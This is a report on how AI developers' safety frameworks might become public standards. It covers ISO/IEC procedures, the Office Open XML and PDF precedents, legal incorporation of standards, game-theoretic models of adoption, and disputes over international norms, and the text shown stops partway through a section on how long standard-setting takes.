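# Whether AI developers' own safety practices can become stable public standards

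## Standards, standards bodies and the safety practices of AI developers

A technical standard is a written rule about how to make, test, describe or run something. Standards fix the width of a bank card, the thread of a screw and the dashboard symbol for an overheating engine. They are voluntary until a legislator or regulator writes them into law, though buyers can make them compulsory in practice by refusing to buy anything that doesn't comply.

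Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, have published safety rules. Each company wrote rules for its own models, to limit severe harms such as help with biological weapons. Parts of these rules now appear in laws and draft standards. Whether they can become lasting rules for everyone depends a good deal on who writes standards and what those standards are for.

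### What counts as a standard

Büthe and Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), attribute about 85 percent of international product standards to two organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC Guide 2, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The document must provide rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" and aim at "the optimum degree of order in a given context".

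The definition requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. Consensus here means the absence of sustained opposition, which is less than unanimity. The approval requirement excludes anything a company issues on its own authority, however good it is. A note to the definition, which the Croatian standards institute HZN reproduces, adds that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience", and a young field may have few such results.

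Büthe and Mattli's own definition, quoted in Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, is wider. It describes international standards as rules "established by expert bodies" that prescribe "de jure or de facto" the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product. This includes the output of business consortia and open-source communities. Roberts and Ziosi reject it for their own study because it covers too many kinds of document to analyse together. Both definitions are useful for studying what becomes of company practices, since a practice may meet the wide one for years before it meets the narrow one, if it ever does.

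A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has approved under its procedures. A de facto standard is a practice that most of a market follows although no such body has approved it. According to the U.S. National Academies, the market can produce a de facto standard when a firm's product becomes so widespread that its specifications guide what other firms do, as happened with the architecture of the IBM personal computer. The firm that promotes such a standard usually wants something in return, such as market share or licence fees.

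In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) list four ways to set a standard. A single public agency can write the specification and impose it. Several agencies, none with exclusive authority, can each write one and compete for users. Private firms can compete in the same way, which is how Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc became standards. Or the interested parties can work together in a private organisation that they already accept as the proper forum. This last method is the main source of product standards in most industries and most countries.

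ISO has a stake in how formal standards are distinguished from informal ones. Its *International standards and “private standards”* (2010) reserves the term "international standard" for documents produced through an open, consensus-based process with worldwide participation, and classifies consortium specifications and retailers' food rules separately. ISO concedes, however, that some consortium specifications have become de facto international standards.

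### Who sits in the standards bodies

A standards body is an organisation that writes and approves standards through formal consensus procedures. Most of the important ones are private associations with public recognition, although many people take them for arms of the state. Büthe and Mattli note that "states and governments as such cannot be members" of ISO or IEC. ISO admits one national standards body per country, such as the American National Standards Institute and the British Standards Institution, both of which are private.

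ISO and the IEC are private bodies with ties to government. ISO says that in developing countries its national member is often a government department. According to the Geneva Internet Platform's *International Organization for Standardization*, every ISO member either belongs to its government or holds a mandate from it. The engineering users' association EEMUA calls the IEC "quasi-governmental", although the IEC's national committees draw experts from industry, associations and universities as well as government.

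Most of the people who draft standards work for companies, which pay for their time and travel. At the end of 2009, ISO estimated that about 50,000 people took part in its work, in more than 2,400 working groups. Consumer groups, trade unions and other non-commercial interests may join, but Büthe and Mattli find that they tend to have too few seats. They also conclude that influence depends on taking part. In their survey, which drew 1,385 responses from manufacturing firms in the United States and four European countries, both American and European firms rated early involvement as the most important reason for getting their way.

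European national bodies also write common standards through the private regional organisations CEN and CENELEC, the latter for electrical technology, which are now drafting the standards that accompany the European Union's AI Act. A European firm therefore has the support of a single national body, and often a common European position, when it goes to ISO. American firms, which include most frontier AI developers, face several hundred competing standards organisations at home and have no structure for presenting a common position abroad. This difference showed in the survey, where 93 percent of European respondents agreed that standards should come first and foremost from the international level, against 52 percent of Americans. The data are from 2001 and 2002 and cover industries such as steel and chemicals, so they are only weak evidence about AI.

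The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states, though companies can take part in its technical work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes this political setting as a handicap, and considers SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, the best-established forum in the field. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that carry internet traffic, is at the other extreme, with no national delegations or formal membership. Engineers join its mailing lists and meetings as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time.

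The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the U.S. Department of Commerce, with federal employees and no members, so it belongs in none of these groups. When NIST issued its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, it consulted widely but decided the final text itself. The American government does not look to its own agencies for most of its standards. An internal Commerce Department order calls for the department to rely on voluntary standards "whenever feasible" and to take part in the bodies that write them where the public interest warrants it.

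ISO and IEC have agreed that their standards should meet the needs of everyone concerned, including public authorities, but should not seek to set or drive public policy, which the two organisations leave to governments. Büthe and Mattli doubt that this separation holds, because they find rule-making by technical experts to be "highly political". For example, a common standard that matches one firm's existing product may force its rival to redesign and retool.

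### Coordination and externalities

How hard it is to get firms to follow a standard depends on who gains from it. Abbott and Snidal build their account of standards on this point in *International 'standards' and international governance* (2001). Their working paper from the year before contrasts two situations from game theory, the coordination game and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A coordination standard lets products or firms work together, so each adopter gains when others adopt it. In the early 1900s, a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore while crews from Washington, Philadelphia and New York stood by because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Suppose two neighbouring towns would both be safer if their hose couplings matched. They may disagree over whose coupling to adopt, because the town that switches must pay for the conversion. But once one town has chosen a coupling,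 the other does best to choose the same one, and neither has a reason to switch back later, so nobody needs to enforce the standard.

An externality standard, such as a pollution limit, restricts harm to outsiders, so adopters pay for benefits that go largely to others. Suppose that two factories drain into the same lake, that a filter costs its owner 3, and that each filter makes the water cleaner by an amount worth 2 to each factory. If both install filters, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. Each factory is therefore better off by 1 without a filter, whatever the other does, so neither installs one, although both would prefer that both did. The gap between private cost and public benefit is wider if people who own no factory swim in the lake. Agreeing on a good filter standard doesn't change these incentives,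 so somebody has to enforce it by inspecting factories, fining violators or refusing to buy from them.

Abbott and Snidal combine this distinction with another, between effects that come from physical activity or technology and effects that come from public policy, such as the costs one country's law imposes on firms elsewhere. Roberts and Ziosi apply the resulting scheme to AI and find comparatively little demand for standards that make different companies' systems work together. Much more of the effort has gone into making AI safer and aligning rules across jurisdictions. They argue that companies adopt interoperability standards with little prompting, but typically need some push from regulation, reputation or commerce to adopt standards against physical harm.

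That puts AI safety in an area where standard-setting has had fewer successes. According to an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the successful efforts have largely concerned interoperability and performance, where producers and large buyers want much the same thing. But a safety standard can also serve companies' interests. A common test for dangerous capabilities would protect outsiders, and it would also spare a company from running a different test for every government that asks. How easily a safety practice spreads probably depends a lot on how much it benefits the companies that adopt it.

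### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and identifies nine recurring elements. The central ones form a conditional promise. The company names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company promises to test its models at stated times, and thoroughly enough to bring out their full ability. When a model comes near a threshold, the company promises to protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters, which a thief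 could copy and run) and to restrict what users can obtain from it. If the safeguards are not ready, it promises to halt deployment or development. The remaining elements cover oversight and revision of the framework. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and provisions for revision in all of them.

A company's safety framework is not a standard under Guide 2, because no recognised body has approved it. The elements that nearly all the companies' frameworks share are closer to a de facto standard, though METR compared only the written frameworks, not the companies' practices. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

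### Four tests for a stable public norm

There is no agreed point at which a company's practice becomes a public rule. In this report, a rule counts as a stable public norm if it meets all four of the tests below, which are the report's own.

1. Public authorship: someone other than the regulated firms has the final say over the text. A company may write every word of the first draft, provided that others can change it or throw it out.
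2. General reach: the rule binds or guides firms that did not write it, including late entrants and firms that dislike it.
3. Durability: the rule survives a firm's change of mind and a change of government. A promise that its author can withdraw by uploading a new version fails, and so does an official policy that lasts only as long as the administration behind it.
4. Outside checking: people who do not work for the firm can find out whether it complies. They need access to evidence, and they need to be able to read the rule. ISO and IEC keep most of their standards behind a paywall, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out, so even a formal standard can fall short.

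A rule can meet some of these tests and fail others. The Blu-ray format applied to manufacturers that had no part in designing it, but its owners kept control of the text. A statute like Senate Bill 53 binds every large frontier developer but lets each write the framework it must follow. National standards bodies have the final say on an ISO standard, although the experts who draft it may come largely from the firms that will use it. A safety framework backed only by the company's word does worst, because the company writes it, applies it to itself and can rewrite it.

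Frontier developers' safety practices could currently become public standards by three routes: formal standards bodies, legislation that copies what companies already do, and a standards authority run by the industry. Which practices could pass the four tests, and by which route?

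## How a private document becomes a public standard

Companies can't propose new standards to ISO or vote on them. A company that wants its own practice to become an international standard therefore needs a national standards body, or another organisation that ISO and the IEC recognise, to propose it. Other countries' national bodies can then ask for changes and vote on the result.

The rules for turning a private document into a public standard have just changed. In a circular to its members, ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the start date for a single rulebook shared with the IEC. Much of what follows comes from that rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The older rules still matter because they governed the best-known attempt to turn one company's document into an international standard.

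### From proposal to publication

ISO and the IEC divide their work among technical committees. A country can join a committee as a participating member, which has to vote on the committee's drafts, or as an observer. If a subject is not yet ready for a standard, the committee can study it as a preliminary item for up to 24 months.

The formal process starts with a proposal. According to ISO/IEC (2026), the participating members vote on it for 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. At least four of them must also promise to provide experts for the work, or five in a committee with more than 16 participating members. A country that votes no must give a reason, or its vote doesn't count.

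A working group of experts then writes a working draft. National bodies nominate most of these experts, but ISO expects them to act independently rather than as national delegates. Companies employ most of the people who draft standards, so a firm can probably influence the wording most at this stage.

The text next goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. Members usually have eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The text may go through several drafts before the chair judges that there is consensus. Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition to substantial issues "by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also have tried to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

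This definition gives the chair a lot of discretion. An objector must state the objection at a minuted meeting and maintain it. The committee's leaders then decide, case by case, which interests are concerned and whether the objectors are an important part of them. If they are, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but they don't have to succeed, and ISO/IEC give objectors no veto. In doubtful cases, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the matter. The chair can also skip the committee draft if the working group already agrees.

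After that, votes replace consensus. The enquiry vote lasts 12 weeks and is open to every national body, on the principle that ISO calls "one country, one vote". A draft passes if it meets two conditions:

1. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour.
2. No more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

The second condition gives countries outside the committee a chance to block a text that its members support. Both counts exclude abstentions and negative votes without technical comments. If 11 of a committee's 41 participating members abstain, 20 of the remaining 30 votes are enough, even though 20 is less than half of the membership.

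A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and usually puts a final draft to a six-week approval vote under the same two conditions. Nobody can change the technical content at that point, and any comments are held until the next review.

The standard comment and voting periods add up to 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), not including drafting time. ISO used to offer committees tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months. Under the new rules, the central office instead cancels any project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, with a single possible extension of up to 12 months. A committee that had started work on safety frameworks when METR introduced the idea in 2023 would be at or near that limit now. Because disagreements take time to resolve, the deadline may also help opponents defeat a standard by delaying it.

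The committee has to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw a standard within five years of its first edition, and each confirmation can last up to 12 years. Under ISO's timetable, these review dates replace the older systematic review starting in May 2027. A company practice becomes more durable once ISO publishes it as a standard, because no single firm can then withdraw the text.

### What a committee can publish instead

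A committee that can't agree on an international standard can often publish something weaker. The options differ mainly in who has to approve them.

| Document | Approval | Content | Lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Standard | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Requirements | No fixed limit, first review within five years |
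| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of participating members' votes | May include requirements | No fixed limit, first review within five years |
| Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority of participating members' votes | May include requirements | Six years at most |
| Technical Report | Simple majority of participating members' votes | Information only | No fixed limit, first review within five years |
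| International Workshop Agreement | Consensus among the people at the workshop | Whatever the workshop decides | Six years at most |

A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing, or a draft that has been voted down. ISO and the IEC allow competing Technical Specifications, so two camps could each publish one on the same subject. A Publicly Available Specification is meant for an urgent market need, and a committee can use it to republish an outside organisation's document after a single eight-week ballot.

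The workshop agreement is the easiest ISO document for a company to obtain. Any company may propose a workshop, though a management board must approve the proposal. Any organisation may register to take part. National bodies do not vote on the text, so an agreement among frontier developers could carry the ISO name without any country having approved its content. It would lapse after six years unless ISO turned it into another kind of document, which would usually require a vote.

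### The fast track

Until this year, an outside organisation with the right status could use the fast-track procedure to send a finished document to a vote without the usual drafting stages. Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007), a copy of an ISO announcement, describes how this worked in JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, which includes the AI subcommittee SC 42. JTC 1's members had one month to review the document, and then all national bodies had five months to vote. There was no vote on whether the work was needed, no ISO working group and no committee draft, so countries that had no part in writing the document got their first formal say when it was complete.

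JTC 1 also had a route called PAS transposition, after "Publicly Available Specification", though it led to a full international standard, not the weaker document of that name. JTC 1 first approved an organisation as a submitter, and the organisation could then submit specifications it had already published. Much of the scrutiny therefore fell on the organisation and its procedures, and the specification skipped the same drafting stages as on the fast track.

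The new rules merge both routes into one adoption process. Any participating member may propose a document from any source if the document's owner agrees. A consortium or similar organisation can also apply to become a "recognized submitter", a status that initially lasts two years. The process still skips the drafting stages, but the committee must now first agree to begin it. That vote lasts four weeks and requires a two-thirds majority, and the enquiry vote follows.

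### Office Open XML and PDF

Office Open XML is the file format behind Microsoft's .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files. Microsoft wrote the specification and gave it to Ecma International, an industry association, which worked on it with other companies and published it as an Ecma standard. Ecma submitted it to JTC 1 for the fast track in December 2006.

A rival format, OpenDocument (ODF), was already an international standard. According to Google, which supported ODF and competed with Microsoft, participating members had approved ODF 23 to 0. Office Open XML failed both conditions at its first ballot, which closed on 2 September 2007, and passed only after a second count in March 2008.

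| Condition | September 2007 | March 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participating members in favour (at least 66.7%) | 53% | 75% |
| All votes against (at most 25%) | 26% | 14% |

National bodies had sent in 3,500 comments with their first votes. According to ISO (2008), removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008, or about 200 a day. Delegates discussed the issues national bodies considered most important, such as accessibility and date formats, and dealt with the rest by voting. They also split the format into a strict version and a transitional one that kept features needed for old documents. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did so for the format to be approved.

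Microsoft's *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008) claimed support from 86 percent of the national bodies that voted. This matches the count in Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft's OOXML is an ISO Standard*, which was 10 votes against out of 71, leaving 61 in favour. ISO's figure of 75 percent is lower because it covers only the participating members.

Critics of the format looked at who had voted. After the first ballot, Leenaars, in *ooXML*, tentatively counted 14 votes against among JTC 1's 30 original members. JTC 1 then had 41 participating members, which suggests that about eleven had joined more recently. Their votes counted equally, so the two-thirds condition protects a committee less well if countries can join shortly before a vote. *News flash* (2008), from the OpenDoc Society, which promoted ODF, named China, India, Brazil, Canada, South Africa and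 Iran among the countries that still voted no in 2008, though each country's vote counted the same regardless of its size.

*OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO*, published by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that the European Commission had asked several national bodies about alleged irregularities. These questions show that the dispute had moved beyond the format's technical merits, though they were not a finding of wrongdoing.

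The national standards bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela filed appeals over OOXML, according to a paper that Groklaw (2008) reproduced. *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* explains that members of the ISO and IEC management boards could vote to drop the appeals or to set up a conciliation panel. None of the appeals won the two-thirds support it needed to go further. In August 2008 the boards cleared the standard for publication, according to the ISO release in Quality Digest's *ISO and IEC members OK DIS 29500* (2008).

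National bodies can still appeal within eight weeks of a decision. They may argue that a committee broke the rules, or that its decision harms trade or a public interest such as safety. An appeal against a draft standard must also concern a question of principle or a threat to ISO's or the IEC's reputation.

Under the new adoption process, a sponsor can no longer rescue a document as happened in 2008, by amending the text after the vote and asking opponents to reconsider. The adoption now ends if the enquiry vote fails, or if it succeeds but the comments call for immediate changes to the text. The document can then go through ordinary drafting only if its sponsor chose that option at the start.

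Adobe's PDF took a similar route with little opposition. Adobe had published the specification since 1993, and many other companies already made software that read and wrote PDF files. In 2007 Adobe gave version 1.7 to AIIM, a trade association for document management, to submit to ISO. ISO published it in July 2008 as ISO 32000-1. An ISO committee, rather than Adobe alone, was responsible for the next major version, PDF 2.0, which came out in 2017.

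PDF and Office Open XML each began as one company's product and reached ISO as a finished text. The most obvious difference is that PDF had no established rival, whereas Office Open XML threatened companies and governments that had invested in ODF, the existing standard for office documents. The fast track worked smoothly for PDF because most of the market had already adopted the format, but it gave opponents of Office Open XML very little time to resolve their objections.

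### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

An ISO standard is voluntary until a government refers to it in law, and governments do this in different ways.

In the United States, the usual method is incorporation by reference. An agency issues a regulation requiring firms to follow a named standard, which then has the force of law even though the regulation doesn't reprint it. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 tells federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where they can, instead of writing their own. An agency can decline if such a standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but it has to explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget.

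Under OMB's Circular A-119, a consensus body should be open to interested parties and balanced among them, follow due process and hear appeals. A company's safety framework doesn't come from such a body, so the preference in the 1995 Act wouldn't apply to it. An agency could still cite the framework in a regulation.

When an agency incorporates a standard into a regulation, it adopts a particular edition, and a later edition has no legal effect until the agency amends the regulation. Some American workplace safety rules still cite standards from the 1960s. Adopting a fixed edition prevents a private body from changing the law by revising its own document, but the regulation can quickly fall out of date in a field where good practice changes within months.

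In the European Union, the process starts with legislation, which states what a product must achieve, often in general terms. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the European Commission can then ask CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, to write the technical detail. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a harmonised standard. A firm that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the firm meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

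Firms may comply without following a harmonised standard, but then they have to prove that their method is good enough, so most have a strong reason to use the standard even though it is voluntary. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw its legal effect. The EU's AI Act relies on this system, though the standards for it are late. If the standards bodies refuse a request or fail to deliver, the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" under certain conditions.

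In both the United States and the EU, some laws depend on standards that people must pay to read. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a non-profit group could post standards online without charge once they had become part of the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to the harmonised standards at issue in a toy safety case. These rulings would make a practice that became law through either system easier for outsiders to read, which is the minimum they need to check it.

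World trade law can require governments to use a standard they had no wish to adopt. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member government that sets mandatory rules for products must use the relevant international standard as a basis for them, if one exists or is about to be finished. It can depart from the standard only where following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal. A government that follows the standard gets some protection, since the agreement presumes that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

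Peru used Article 2.4 against the European Union in a dispute over sardines. EU law reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species, while an international food standard allowed Peru to sell a related fish under a qualified name such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002. It also held that an international standard can count under the agreement even if it was adopted without consensus, so a standard can constrain even governments that strongly objected to it.

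The agreement covers goods and not services, so it is unclear how far it applies to AI models that customers use over the internet. Who wrote the standard also matters. ISO/IEC note that a WTO committee has set six principles for international standards, including openness, transparency, and impartiality and consensus. In a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body found in 2012 that an international agreement on dolphin protection did not qualify as a standards body because countries could join only by invitation. A standards authority that only American AI developers could join would probably fail to qualify for the same reason.

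## How disagreement changes the outcome

ISO and the IEC apply the same voting rules to every proposal, but some pass almost unopposed while others, such as Office Open XML, end in appeals. The outcome depends partly on what firms gain or lose by adopting the standard and partly on what they disagree about.

### Why some standards enforce themselves

Suppose firms A and B must each choose between two technical standards, X and Y. Their products work together only if both choose the same one, but A prefers X and B prefers Y, perhaps because each has already built products around its preferred standard. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

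| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A chooses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

As with the two towns' hose couplings, neither firm gains by switching alone once their choices match. If both choose X, for example, B gets 2 and would get nothing by switching. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium when nobody can gain by switching alone. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, so whichever one the firms reach will last.

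Agreeing on a standard can still be difficult, because each firm may hold out for its favourite. In a third equilibrium, each firm picks its own favourite with probability 3/5. Their choices then fail to match 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and each firm averages 1.2, less than the 2 it would get if both chose the other firm's favourite. Talking in a committee or moving first can prevent this. Once A has visibly committed to X, B gets 2 if it also chooses X and 0 if it doesn't.

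In November 2024, the AI developer Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data such as calendars and databases. Without a common protocol, connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could require 1,000 connectors. With one, each application and tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, announced support for its Model Context Protocol within about five months of its release, though no regulator required it. OpenAI gave up little by using a rival's protocol, since its own customers gained access to more tools. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The protocol became a de facto standard in about a year. It had no entrenched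 rival, so it was an easier case than the one in the table.

### Why safety standards usually need a penalty

Suppose that two companies, A and B, sell AI models and must each decide whether to adopt a costly safety practice, such as a month of extra testing before each release. If only one adopts it, the other releases sooner and takes some of its customers.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
| --- | --- | --- |
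| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not adopt** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firms are in the same position as the two factories on the lake. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by not adopting: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B adopts, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same is true of B, so neither adopts, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both adopted. Even a sincere agreement to adopt doesn't change these payoffs, so each firm still gains 1 by breaking it.

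If a firm that doesn't adopt pays a penalty *p*, it gets 4 − *p* when its rival adopts and 1 − *p* when its rival doesn't. Adopting is better in the first case if 3 > 4 − *p* and in the second if 0 > 1 − *p*. Both conditions reduce to *p* > 1, so any penalty above 1 makes adopting each firm's best choice whatever the other does.

Lost contracts, higher insurance premiums or legal liability would work in place of a fine, and so would a reward of more than 1 for adopters. The firm will also consider its chance of escaping detection, so if inspectors catch only one violator in four, the fine has to exceed 4.

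Among other simplifications, this model has the firms choose only once, whereas real competitors choose repeatedly. Suppose each firm adopts the safety practice as long as the other does, and stops for good after a breach. A firm that cheats then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Cheating leaves the firm no better off if it values each round at least one-third as much as the round before. But this arrangement works only if the firms can see each other's breaches, and it becomes harder to sustain as more firms join.

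The table also includes only the firms' payoffs, not harm to the public, so two firms could agree on a practice that suits them both and does little for anyone else. And the model assumes that both firms know the payoffs, agree on what adoption means and face an enforcer who acts fairly. In practice they may dispute all of this. A penalty can even start a new dispute like the one in the first table, because once firms must adopt some version of a safety practice, each has a reason to fight for the version that is least burdensome for it.

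### Four kinds of disagreement

People who oppose a standard may be objecting to quite different things.

Some disagreements are about facts or measurement. Two developers may disagree about whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether a particular test would reveal that it can. Better evidence could settle this, so waiting to set a standard may be sensible. A committee that writes one before the evidence exists may entrench a bad test.

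Firms may agree that a test works but disagree about who should pay for it. A test that costs the same for every model burdens a small company more than a large one. More evidence won't resolve this disagreement, but a compromise might, such as a cheaper test for smaller firms or a longer transition period.

Some disputes are about values and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts and there were no costs. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of fairness in language models. No single formula defines a fair result, discrimination laws differ between countries, and making a model fairer may reduce its accuracy. A committee can define terms and describe ways to measure bias, but it has no technical basis for deciding how much accuracy to give up. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said value-laden subjects were one of the main difficulties for standards bodies.

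A company may accept a rule's content but deny that a particular regulator, foreign government or industry group has the right to impose it. A standards body can't easily settle this dispute when its own authority is in question. Opponents may take their proposal to another forum or ignore its decision.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell a technical objection from a commercial one. Büthe and Mattli write in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), an article for The Regulatory Review, that in international standard-setting "the politics are conducted in technical language". A firm that objects to the cost of a test has an incentive to criticise its accuracy instead, because that argument carries more weight in a technical committee. One sign of this is that the firm keeps objecting after others have fixed the flaw it complained about.

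### Disputes over application and validity

Some disputes do not harm a rule. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) divides disputes over international norms into two types. In a dispute over application, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, they disagree about whether the norm itself is right.

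Nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, so disputes over how to apply it are normal. Resolving these disputes makes the rule more precise. A dispute over whether the rule is valid, however, challenges the shared belief that people ought to follow it. A norm can survive many breaches if others still call them breaches and most parties still comply. Once breaches become common and nobody condemns them, the norm is decaying.

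Deitelhoff and Zimmermann illustrate the first type with the "responsibility to protect", which UN members adopted in 2005. It makes each state responsible for protecting its people from genocide and similar crimes, and makes other states responsible for acting if that state badly fails to do so. When Myanmar's military government refused foreign aid after a devastating storm, France's foreign minister proposed applying the norm, but other governments disagreed. Their disagreement clarified that the norm doesn't generally cover natural disasters, unless the government is itself responsible for massive harm to its people.

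Their example of the second type is commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), the intergovernmental body that sets catch limits, passed a moratorium in 1982. The United States threatened trade sanctions against countries that kept whaling, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. The threatened penalty worked, much as in the second table, but the dispute moved from how to apply the ban to whether there should be one. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan did so in 2019 after leaving the IWC.

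The whaling dispute combined disagreements about facts, values and procedure. The IWC's founding treaty aimed to conserve whales for the sake of an orderly whaling industry. Campaigners in the 1970s pointed to scientific uncertainty about whale numbers, but also to the animals' intelligence and the cruelty of the hunt, concerns that better counts could not resolve. The environmental movement also helped bring non-whaling developing countries into the IWC to reach the three-quarters majority needed for a ban. That gave whaling states grounds to question the procedure as well as the ban itself.

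*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) compared six norms, including the bans on torture and whaling. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to hold when challengers disputed only how they applied, as long as those disputes didn't become permanent. In the four contemporary cases, whether challengers moved to attacking a norm's core claims depended on how fair the parties thought the international institutions' procedures were. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

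Six cases can't establish a general law, and all six norms bound governments, so firms may react differently. Cause may also run the other way, with people challenging a norm because it is already losing support and is safer to attack. Some scholars reject the distinction's hopeful implication that some disputes leave a norm as strong as before. McKeown, whom Deitelhoff and Zimmermann quote, argues that a norm always loses some force when people challenge it in public. Critics of the responsibility to protect similarly see its uneven application as evidence that states never really accepted it.

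The distinction is still useful for AI safety practices. People dispute application when they argue about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and validity when they argue about whether any threshold should oblige a company to stop development. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes over application when a norm is abstract and when it requires action rather than restraint. Safety frameworks call on companies to test adequately and protect their models sufficiently, so frequent arguments about what counts as adequate would not be a sign of failure.

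Disagreements about facts and costs are usually about how to apply a rule, while disagreements about values and authority are usually about whether the rule is valid. But a firm that keeps losing arguments about cost may come to reject the rule or the body that made it.

### Who wins

*Global Communications and National Power* (1991), by the political scientist Krasner, examines how governments settled disputes over international communications. Krasner argued that the countries could all gain from agreement but disagreed about which agreement to choose. Much earlier work had focused on a different problem, treating international agreements as remedies for market failure. In that work, countries were stuck with an outcome that was bad for all of them, as in the second payoff table, and needed rules and information to escape it.

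Economists would say that these countries were choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the first payoff table, the two matching outcomes are on the frontier, and switching between them moves 1 from one firm's payoff to the other's. Krasner calls this kind of choice a distributional conflict, and he found that the countries' relative power decided the outcome.

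Power also affected whether there were any rules at all. Governments disagreed on basic principles for radio broadcasting across borders and satellite observation of other countries, and power was unequal. No common rules emerged because the stronger side could act without them. In radio spectrum and telecommunications, no country could get what it wanted alone. Two stations transmitting on the same frequency can ruin each other's signal, however powerful their governments are. Countries agreed on rules in these areas, but the rules changed as the balance of power changed.

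Büthe and Mattli instead attribute influence in the private organisations they studied to how well a country's own institutions fitted the international body's procedures, which they call complementarity, rather than to the economic power of states. Those procedures favour people who learn the agenda early and then present a single position. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, their chapter on ISO and the IEC, therefore predicts that countries will do better if their domestic standards bodies are coordinated in a hierarchy.

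The best evidence that disagreement changes the outcome comes from Büthe and Mattli's comparison of two fields. American interests tended to prevail in international accounting standards, where the United States has one main standard-setter, while European interests tended to prevail in product standards, where American firms lack a common position. The United States had the same economic power in both fields, so that can't explain the difference. The comparison draws on surveys of more than two thousand firms and over two hundred interviews, but it covers only two fields.

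Both accounts may be right, but in different settings. Büthe and Mattli studied organisations that had become the uncontested forum for their subject, so the only question was who would get their way within them. Krasner studied governments that could sometimes do without a forum. AI safety has several competing forums, so power may decide which forum prevails, and preparation may then decide who writes its standards.

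### How long it takes

Economic stakes can slow a committee even when its members all want a standard. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured this effect in the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers had to reach "rough consensus" before a standard could go ahead.

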